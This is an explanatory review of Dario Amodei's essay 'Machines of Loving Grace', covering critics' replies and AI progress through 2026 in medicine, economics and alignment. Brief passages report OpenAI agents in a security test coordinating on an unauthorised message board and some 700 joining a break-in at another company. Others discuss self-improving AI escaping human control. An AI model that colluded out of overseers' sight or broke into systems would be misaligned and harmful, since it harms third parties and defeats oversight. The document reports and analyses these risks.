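# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and its reception in October 2024

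## What the essay says and what it means by powerful AI

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on how good the world could become if the development of AI goes well. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. He published the essay on 11 October 2024, and people who work on AI safety began arguing about it within days. Zvi Mowshowitz gathered many of their replies in *AI #86*, the 17 October issue of his weekly newsletter on AI. In the same issue, he called the essay mostly good but disputed a fair amount of it.

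Much of the dispute concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, which is hardest when the system is smarter than the people trying to steer it. Most of Amodei's critics also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Amodei finds that term imprecise and loaded with hype, so he uses "powerful AI" instead.

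### Why Amodei wrote about benefits

Anthropic had talked mostly about AI's dangers, and some readers took Amodei for a pessimist. He answers that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future, and gives four reasons for having said so little about that future. First, market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas human choices can greatly change the odds of disaster. A commentator at The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, agreed with him on this. Second, he feared that an AI company praising AI would sound like a propagandist. Third, heads of AI companies who describe the world after AGI often sound to him like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it dangerous to see companies in that role. Fourth, the small community that discusses radical futures tends to describe them in science-fiction terms, such as uploaded minds and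 space travel. He thinks this makes outsiders stop taking the claims seriously and introduces unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

Amodei wrote the essay because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people and that they also need an outcome worth fighting for. He presents his forecasts as educated guesses and hopes that experts in biology, economics and international relations will write a better version.

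"Machines of Loving Grace" tries both to inspire and to forecast, which makes it hard to hold to account. In a footnote, Amodei says he expects some readers to find his picture tame, and adds that tameness is good for society because it can absorb only so much change at a time. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, objected that a forecaster should report what is likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it. Another reader replied that the essay describes a desirable future and makes no predictions. Mowshowitz thought that Amodei seemed to be predicting how fast things could go, and that a writer who means "as fast as would be wise" has to make that very clear. The text supports Barnett's reading, since Amodei calls his claims predictions and insists that he means them sincerely.

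The sharpest objection to Amodei's restraint came from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on Twitter. Roon called it irresponsible, "a kind of avoidance", to discuss the transformation of human nature and civilisation in anything short of religious terms. When asked whether the industrial revolution had prompted such language, Roon cited *Paradise Lost* and Marx. In a related post, Roon complained about people who describe the creation of a new species in the vocabulary of software sales, and argued that nobody achieves great things without some grandiosity. Mowshowitz "mostly" agreed, but his own worry was narrower. He argued that a writer who must avoid whatever sounds like science fiction has a reason to leave something out of a forecast just because a novelist once imagined it.

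That worry does not quite fit the essay's treatment of mind uploading, the copying of a person's brain into software, which is the clearest test case. Amodei says he leaves it out because, although it is almost certainly possible in principle, it probably lies outside the 5 to 10 years he is discussing. Roon's complaint is harder to answer, because the plain style does make an extraordinary claim easier to overlook. Amodei has kept to his position, adding in January 2026 that prophecies of doom are as unhelpful as prophecies of salvation. Despite his plain language, he has also faced the opposite charge, as in the title of The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*.

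### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei has in mind a model probably similar in form to today's large language models, with six properties.

- **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. By intelligence he means general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.
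- **Interfaces.** It has every channel open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- **Autonomy.** It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- **Control of equipment.** It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory machines through a computer.
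- **Numbers and speed.** The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of copies on the size of computing clusters that he expected by about 2027.
- **Cooperation.** The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces as human colleagues do, perhaps with groups of them tuned for particular jobs.

Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a higher standard than AGI in the usual sense, because an AI that only matched ordinary people would not meet it.

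All the essay's dated claims concern the 5 to 10 years after AI that meets this definition first exists. Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases 7 to 12 years from the time of writing. That range adds two years, for AI that arrives in 2026, to the 5 to 10, so the results would come between 2031 and 2036. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 instead, they would come between 2033 and 2038. A disease that is still incurable today is therefore not evidence against him. The claims also depend on everything going right, including alignment.

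Mowshowitz warned that readers could easily mistake this for a baseline scenario. He does not expect people to solve alignment by default, and he would be very surprised if the world had powerful AI for five or more years while the economy stayed normal and the systems got no stronger. Amodei partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he grants that powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI but argues that experiments, hardware and institutions will limit what the extra intelligence achieves. So the two disagree more about how much further improvement would matter than about whether it would happen.

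### How close AI had come by December 2026

The definition looks closest to being met in mathematics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the risks, Amodei (January 2026) wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. By October they were settling famous ones. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

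However, Amodei's definition requires the same level in most fields, and the evidence from research is more mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments in AI research more efficiently than the best of the human experts they recruited. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Choosing the next experiment well seems to be easier for these systems than coming up with a new idea.

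The autonomy of AI models has grown quickly. In his January essay, Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. By December, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Working unsupervised for weeks, as reliably as an employee, is a further step. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

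Models also do poorly on the robotics clause, at least general-purpose ones. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them control of a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Hundreds of AI copies can already work together. CNN (October 2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, described how about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases over 21 hours. OpenAI agents in a security test organised themselves on an unauthorised message board, and METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of them joined a break-in at another company. Amodei's definition includes the ability to work together but does not specify that people must have approved the purpose.

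Overall, the public evidence suggests AI well beyond that of 2024 but short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. It lacks breadth, dependable work over weeks, and original research outside the areas where a computer can check the answer. Companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the public record may lag. But on that record, the period Amodei's predictions cover had not begun by early December 2026.

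Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", or could take much longer. In January 2026 he repeated the definition almost word for word and said such AI might be one to two years away, which moves the earliest date to 2027. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called powerful AI *likely* if scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power, hold for another year or two. The earliest date has therefore slipped by about a year, while his claim has strengthened from a possibility to an expectation. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, and the slip is within that margin.

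His confidence rests on the long record of scaling and on a feedback loop inside the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. By September, the speed alarmed him. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called it a warning sign and said, "We need to slow down."

### Five areas, with falling confidence

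The essay applies the definition to biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei is surest about biology, where he expects major discoveries to come at least ten times as fast, and he extends the same reasoning to the brain. He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on human choices and institutions that intelligence cannot simply work around. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, since it can help both sides of a conflict, and he offers a strategy for democracies rather than a forecast. He calls work and meaning the most difficult question, though not necessarily the one with the bleakest answer.

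### Work and meaning

Amodei relies on comparative advantage to explain how people will earn a living in the near term if AI can do everything. Under this principle, even a party who is better at every task gains by leaving to others the tasks where its lead is smallest. While AI does 90% of a job, the person who does the remaining 10% becomes far more productive and earns more, and that 10% grows into new work. Even an AI that is better at everything may be expensive to run for some tasks, and people should keep an advantage in the physical world for a good while. He therefore expects the human economy to still make sense slightly after powerful AI arrives.

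He thinks this protection fails in the long run, because AI will become too capable and too cheap. Suppose that an AI does in one hour what takes a person sixty, and that an hour of its time costs one dollar. The person can still sell the same work, but nobody will pay more than about 1.7 cents an hour for it. Comparative advantage guarantees that the person has something to trade, but not that it will earn a living wage. Human wages hold up only while computing power is scarce enough to be worth more in other uses.

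Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion and expects the protection to end "rather fast". He argues that after that, people can live only on resources they own, on services that customers specifically want from a human, or on what society collectively provides. He is reasonably confident that this will be enough if humans keep control of a large share of the world's resources. The economist Tyler Cowen is more relaxed about jobs. He thinks many will still require humans and that total leisure will probably rise, though he is unsure how soon. He reports that AI has so far made him work harder.

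In 2024 Amodei had no settled proposal for supporting people once they could no longer live on wages. He thought a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer, and he suggested an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to some judgement rooted in human values. His suggestions in January 2026 were more conventional. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted progressive taxation and thought rich companies might keep paying employees long after those employees had stopped adding economic value in the traditional sense. Both ideas address income, but neither gives people a sense of purpose.

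On meaning, Amodei writes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to trouble them much. He enjoys video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which produces economic value. He thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships, and that people who want achievement could still spend years on a hard project, as researchers, aspiring actors and company founders do now. It does not seem to him to matter very much if an AI could do the project better or if nobody pays for it.

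Mowshowitz partly agrees, noting that chess players have carried on happily even though machines beat all of them. But he suspects that pastimes are not enough, and that activities will feel hollow without an "ultimate reason" beyond the activities themselves. He has no solution, and thinks it isn't especially crazy to let AI systems help look for one.

The chess example supports Amodei only in part, because it shows that people can bear being worse than a machine at something they love, but not that they can bear being unnecessary. Today's chess players live among people whose work others depend on, and many have such work themselves. Amodei's own examples have the same weakness, since a researcher wants to discover something nobody knows and a founder usually wants customers. Without that usefulness, the work would still be difficult, which may satisfy some people but not others. Cowen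 expects the opposite problem, so much meaning that it exhausts people, but he bases this on the high stakes of the coming decades, which would not last for ever.

By January 2026 Amodei had moved human purpose onto his list of risks. He still thought people could find purpose in stories and projects they love, but he now said that society must first break the link between economic value and self-worth, and might handle that badly. He also worried that an AI might guide people at every step, giving them a good life but no freedom or pride in accomplishment.

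The 2024 essay closes with a happier picture, the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels whose values Amodei considers a winning strategy. Mowshowitz objected that the Culture succeeds because of the Minds, the superintelligent machines that run it, while its humans sit around "playing tiddlywinks all day".

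## How fast AI could speed up medicine and economic growth

Amodei's forecasts for medicine and for poor countries both depend on how much difference extra intelligence makes. He wants people to ask how much faster a task goes if it gets more intelligence and everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. The idea comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, another pilot is of little use. Amodei takes a position between two views he rejects, that very capable AI would remake the world in days and that it would change little because experiments and institutions already limit the pace of progress.

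Amodei names five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which he thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical laws, which are the only absolute limit. Given time, intelligence can find ways around the other four, for example by designing a bigger accelerator or by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals.

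Benjamin Riley, who writes the newsletter Cognitive Resonance, objected to Amodei's framework of treating intelligence as an input like labour. In *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, Riley (2024) called it a capitalistic understanding of intellectual pursuits and mocked Amodei for rattling off the limits before spending some 10,000 words on the benefits. The framework does assume that intelligence is a single thing that can be increased, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that researchers dispute this. His best answer is that he does not need a unit of measurement, only the claim that a field would move faster with many more excellent researchers. But that claim assumes researchers with the full range of skills, and an AI could be superb at some parts of the job and poor at others.

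### Why Amodei expects ten times the pace in biology

Amodei describes AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new instruments. Many biologists doubt that AI can help them much, because it can analyse data but cannot improve bad data. Amodei thinks they misunderstand the kind of AI he is describing, and Mowshowitz found his argument "spot on".

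Amodei's argument starts from his own estimate that a very small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack cancer.

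He then argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries, and he gives three reasons. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began as afterthoughts with little funding. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, he suspects that hundreds remain to be made.

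These signs are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and students, which help them succeed again. Amodei himself says that promising work, such as that on mRNA vaccines, often waited years because it lacked support from other scientists. More intelligence would not necessarily remove that human constraint.

From there he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, delivering the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He does not expect a hundredfold gain, because 100 years of progress in a single year would require too many things to work the first time. He is open, though, to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks experiments impose an unavoidable delay, but that a great deal can happen at once after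 it.

Suppose that a share *s* of the time a research project takes cannot be shortened. Even if AI cuts the rest to zero, the project still takes *s* of its original time, so the speed-up is at most 1/*s*. If a quarter of the time is spent waiting for cells, animals or patients, AI can make the project at most four times faster. A tenfold gain requires *s* to be 10% or less, and a hundredfold gain requires 1% or less. Amodei can reply that this limits how quickly one project finishes, whereas a field can run ten times as many projects at once. That works if the numbers of laboratories, animals and volunteers also grow to match, and if the projects are independent.

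Niko McCarty, an editor at the science publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks that many of the obstacles are physical. His *Levers for Biological Progress*, published three weeks after Amodei's essay, points out that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has stopped falling since 2020. Nobody knows what hundreds of the genes do in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, and biologists cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will work inside it. Automating experiments is also difficult. One laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To detect it, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in a dish.

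McCarty doubts that biologists have enough good data to train a superintelligence that could do its best work in their field. Amodei's best answer is that he expects AI to invent better instruments, and McCarty's own proposed remedies support this answer. One is to replace *E. coli*, which doubles every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in under ten. McCarty also accepts that AI would probably help to solve these problems faster. But if AI needs better data before it can be a great biologist, the first few years after powerful AI arrives may be spent building tools, and Amodei's 5 to 10 years would then look short for the cures he predicts.

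### Whether drug trials would hold everything up

New drugs still have to be tested in people, first in small groups to check safety and find a dose, and finally in large Phase III trials to see whether they work. Amodei thinks these trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Approval goes faster when a drug or vaccine works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have needed only two. He allows about a year per drug, and repeated that figure in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

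Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei had confused the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. The chance of success depends on the drug, while the time depends mostly on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the disease to run its course. Osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, is the best example. Researchers can test drugs on a type of rat that predicts human results unusually well, and 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare. A trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

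Amodei's best answer is that a much more effective drug needs a much smaller trial. If a dozen people in the comparison group broke bones and nobody on the drug did, few would doubt that it worked. But researchers would still have to wait for those fractures, and for side effects that take years to appear. The problem is worst for ageing, where proof of longer life could take decades. Amodei largely accepts this. He says progress would need reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers can see early whether a treatment works. In a footnote, he adds that people might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without yet knowing it.

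Teslo also wants more early markers of this kind, but argues that the main obstacles are institutional. Getting bone density accepted as a stand-in for fractures in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory path was long and unclear. AI could analyse the data faster, but somebody would first have to persuade the companies to share it.

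Still, slow trials may hold back the compressed 21st century less than Teslo's argument might suggest, because progress also depends on how many trials succeed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised that to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, though none of them any sooner. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at the cancer start-up Noetik, is trying to raise the success rate. In *AI After Drug Development*, he says that good ideas for drugs are rarely scarce and that the real expense is testing them. Noetik wants to predict which patients will respond to a drug. Mahajan would consider it a success to cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70%, which would mean six times as many drugs succeed. He also says it is not obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

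### The predictions for disease and lifespan

Amodei bases his list on what he thinks human scientists would achieve in a century without AI. It includes prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most genetic diseases, and cuts of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths. He expects Alzheimer's to become preventable, perhaps quite simply once scientists have used better instruments to find its cause, but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

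Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain and expects cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. He expects part of this progress to come from new drugs and better ways of measuring and stimulating neurons. He also hopes AI research will contribute, because scientists can experiment on artificial neural networks far more easily than on living brains. AI coaches could also help people change their behaviour. He is less sure about conditions such as psychopathy, which may come from the structure of the brain.

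Amodei says that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 87% in 100 years, which fits "most", but a 95% fall would take about 148 years. If AI delivered only 50 years of progress, the low end of his range, the rate would fall by about 64%. The 95% cut he forecasts would therefore require cancer research to progress faster than its past trend, even after the speed-up from AI. That could happen, since progress against a disease need not be smooth.

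The lifespan forecast has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and Amodei thinks another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". But much of the earlier gain came, as he acknowledges, from saving children, which does not slow ageing. He also notes that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years, which is better evidence. Mowshowitz considers longer life more important than everything else on the list combined. He also agrees that people who survive the first decade or so in good health might then gain more than a year of life expectancy each year.

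### Growth in poor countries

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could spread to even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Some treatments are easy to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, and top-down campaigns have worked before, as with smallpox. He suggests that a good goal would be for the developing world to become healthier than rich countries are today.

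Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, matching the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late 20th century. The other half would come from new technology spreading naturally, as mobile phones did across Africa. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years.

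The arithmetic works only at the long end of that range. For example, an income of $2,000 a head growing by 20% a year would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per head was around $13,000 when Amodei wrote the essay. His 20% also refers to the whole economy, so income per head would grow more slowly if the population were growing. With population growth of 2.5% a year, roughly the region's recent rate, it would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

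In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Tyler Cowen says he expects slower progress than Amodei does because he sees human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as greater constraints. The essayist T. Greer also questions whether new technology can produce economic gains within 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz accuses people who argue this way of "intelligence denialism". He says they picture a list of new gadgets instead of millions of brilliant minds working on the obstacles.

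Amodei's best answer to Cowen and Greer is that some changes don't depend on institutions. Phones spread through ordinary markets, and health workers could stop mosquitoes from carrying disease without treating millions of people one by one. He also thinks that medicines generally get used once they are developed. But half of his 20% comes from better decisions, which require governments to accept the advice, and he admits that corruption and weak institutions stand in the way. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes a similar problem in rich countries, noting that Americans have had clever plans for reforming healthcare for decades but have lacked the political will to carry them out. McCarty gives the example of rice that scientists developed to survive two weeks of flooding. When the seeds first reached farmers in South Asia, some refused to sell or trade them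 to members of certain castes. Cowen's objection seems strongest where success depends on people who may not want to change.

### The charge that the forecast is too tame

Other critics thought Amodei too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, read his vision as a lower bound on what people could do once they had removed the biggest risks. Matthew Barnett singled out the economic growth figures as tame, meaning probably wrong. Mowshowitz thought biology could go "extremely fast" if a very rich society badly wanted the results. Such a society could run many experiments in parallel, accept some waste for speed, and design experiments that avoid today's ethical and regulatory restrictions. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks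 on Amodei's list.

That last question is hard to answer because Amodei says that intelligence gradually gets around most limits. He argues that doing so also takes experiments and equipment, even if AI helps to build better AI, but he does not claim to know that no faster route exists. The optimists assume that society is willing to loosen its rules, which Cowen doubts. The economist Matt Clancy remarked that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would be so strange that it is hard to know whose intuitions to trust.

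### What 2025 and 2026 add

Since the period that Amodei's predictions cover has not begun, recent work can only test parts of the argument for a compressed 21st century.

The most relevant discovery came from about 950 Claude agents that searched DNA databases. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that they had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that scientists did not yet know what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery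 on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

The find supports Amodei's claim that many copies of an AI can quickly search data that biologists have already collected. But a database search avoids the slow experiments that worry McCarty. The history of CRISPR is also a reason for caution, since scientists knew about the system for 25 years before turning it into a tool, and the agents have so far only made the initial discovery. If Mestre is right about human guidance, the find is weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising question by itself.

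In work closer to medicine, Claude designed small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, as many drugs do, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms made and tested them, and some bound several times more tightly than the best published result. Designing such a protein used to take months per target, and the laboratory tests still take weeks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most AI discoveries so far have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

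The company has also said that its models sped up aspects of drug design about tenfold, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported in June. This figure resembles Amodei's but covers only part of the work. If that part takes a fifth of drug development time, speeding it up tenfold makes the whole process only about 1.2 times as fast.

AI's record in clinical trials is thinner. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Encouraging results include a positive mid-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Dubach notes in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, found that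 AI drugs tend to do better than others in Phase I but may lose that advantage later. A candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". According to Primack and Rychlewski's summary in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), the review found that drugs developed with AI get stuck in Phase II, as other drugs do, when researchers have to show that a drug works in patients. Investors have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade.

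These results are poor evidence about how well powerful AI would design drugs, because medicines now in late trials began years ago with narrower software, while Amodei's forecast concerns AI that runs the whole research process. The results are better evidence about how long trials take, since a disease progresses at its own pace no matter who designed the drug. The next test is zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Even if the FDA approves it, the success would be hard to credit to AI, because the drug's discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

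## Whether AI would stay under control, and whether democracies should race for it

Amodei's forecasts for medicine and economic growth all depend on AI systems doing what people want. After the opening, he mentions this condition only briefly, in a passage on the laws and habits that slow progress. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get around these constraints, and that "if we have an unaligned AI, we’re back to talking about risks".

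### The assumption of control

Mowshowitz called Amodei's assumption that people would control the AI "assuming the can opener". The phrase comes from a joke about an economist, stranded on an island with tinned food, whose plan for dinner begins "assume a can opener". Mowshowitz did not mind the assumption as a thought experiment, but he objected that Amodei never says how people control the AI, so the kind of control assumed changes from one part of the essay to the next.

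The essay's picture of AI changes between sections. In the passage on laws and habits, AI behaves well because of its own values. In the section on international politics, it is a tool that democratic governments use against their rivals. In the section on work, AI systems might distribute the economy's resources by their own judgement. These roles are hard to combine. An AI with values firm enough to refuse an unlawful order might also refuse to help one group of countries dominate another. If it obeyed every order instead, whether it behaved well would depend on who gave the orders. Mowshowitz found the assumption strangest in the section on politics, because how people keep control of AI largely determines who ends up in power.

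Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the essay to a plan for shaping nuclear explosions. If people could shape explosions however they liked, they could put on wonderful light shows, cut materials precisely and propel aircraft. But nobody knows how to do that, and a bigger bomb would not help. Habryka thought Amodei was in effect forecasting enormous progress on alignment without saying where it would come from. Mowshowitz thought the analogy went too far but was "on point".

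Habryka's objection also affects the timetable. If people have to check an AI's experiments before it runs them, the checking adds research time that AI cannot shorten, and biology speeds up less than tenfold. So Amodei cannot fully separate how much good AI could do from how people control it.

Paul Crowley, another critic Mowshowitz quoted, doubted that the rest of the world would stay recognisable. He found it strange to imagine so many fast-thinking geniuses and then ask what would happen without science-fiction outcomes, which he expected almost immediately. If he is right, the regulators, drug trials and elections in Amodei's forecasts might not last long enough to slow anything down.

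Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, went further and accused Amodei of distracting readers from an intractable problem by reducing it to "almost a footnote". The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defended the essay as a necessary answer to what people are fighting for. He was 97% confident that the control problem is tractable, but put the chance that nobody solves it at 25%. Mowshowitz found the 97% figure absurd and noted that Anthropic claims far less certainty. He thought a 75% chance of success was reasonable if the problem is tractable, though he would adjust it for how fast developers push ahead.

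Shapira's charge is unfair, because Amodei states the condition openly and has written at length about the risks elsewhere. But even Critch, an admirer who defended the essay, saw a one-in-four chance that its central condition would fail.

### AI that improves itself

Crowley's objection is strongest if AI can speed up its own development. Amodei predicted in a footnote that this would matter less than people imagine. In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, published figures relevant to the question.

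According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the real gain, since more code is not necessarily better. The median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is also somewhat too high.

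Claude has improved fastest at reaching goals that somebody else has set. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an alignment problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

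Choosing what to work on is still AI models' weak point. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off track. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so the results show that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than people.

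So far these results fit the footnote fairly well. Faster coding speeds up AI research only until something else runs short. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. If AI took over its own development, Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to determine the pace, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* explained.

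But the footnote is mainly about science outside AI. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, whereas an AI developer can run more experiments by buying more computers. The limits Amodei describes are therefore weakest in AI research. He could be right that medicine will take years and still underestimate how quickly AI could become too capable for people to supervise.

Anthropic says a well-aligned model might find new ways to keep its successors safe, but a badly aligned model's flaws might compound over generations. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company thinks AI will most likely keep accelerating AI development while people keep setting its direction. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a bolder prediction, telling Axios that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help.

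Even then, a runaway process might not follow at once. In a LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter argued that an AI smarter than humans would see the danger in building something much smarter than itself, and would hold off unless it could solve the alignment problem. That might slow AI development, but people would not decide when to stop.

### The entente strategy

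Because AI improves propaganda and surveillance, Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He borrows the name "entente" for a plan to achieve this.

A coalition of democracies would first try to gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building more capable AI quickly, and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991",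 a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left.

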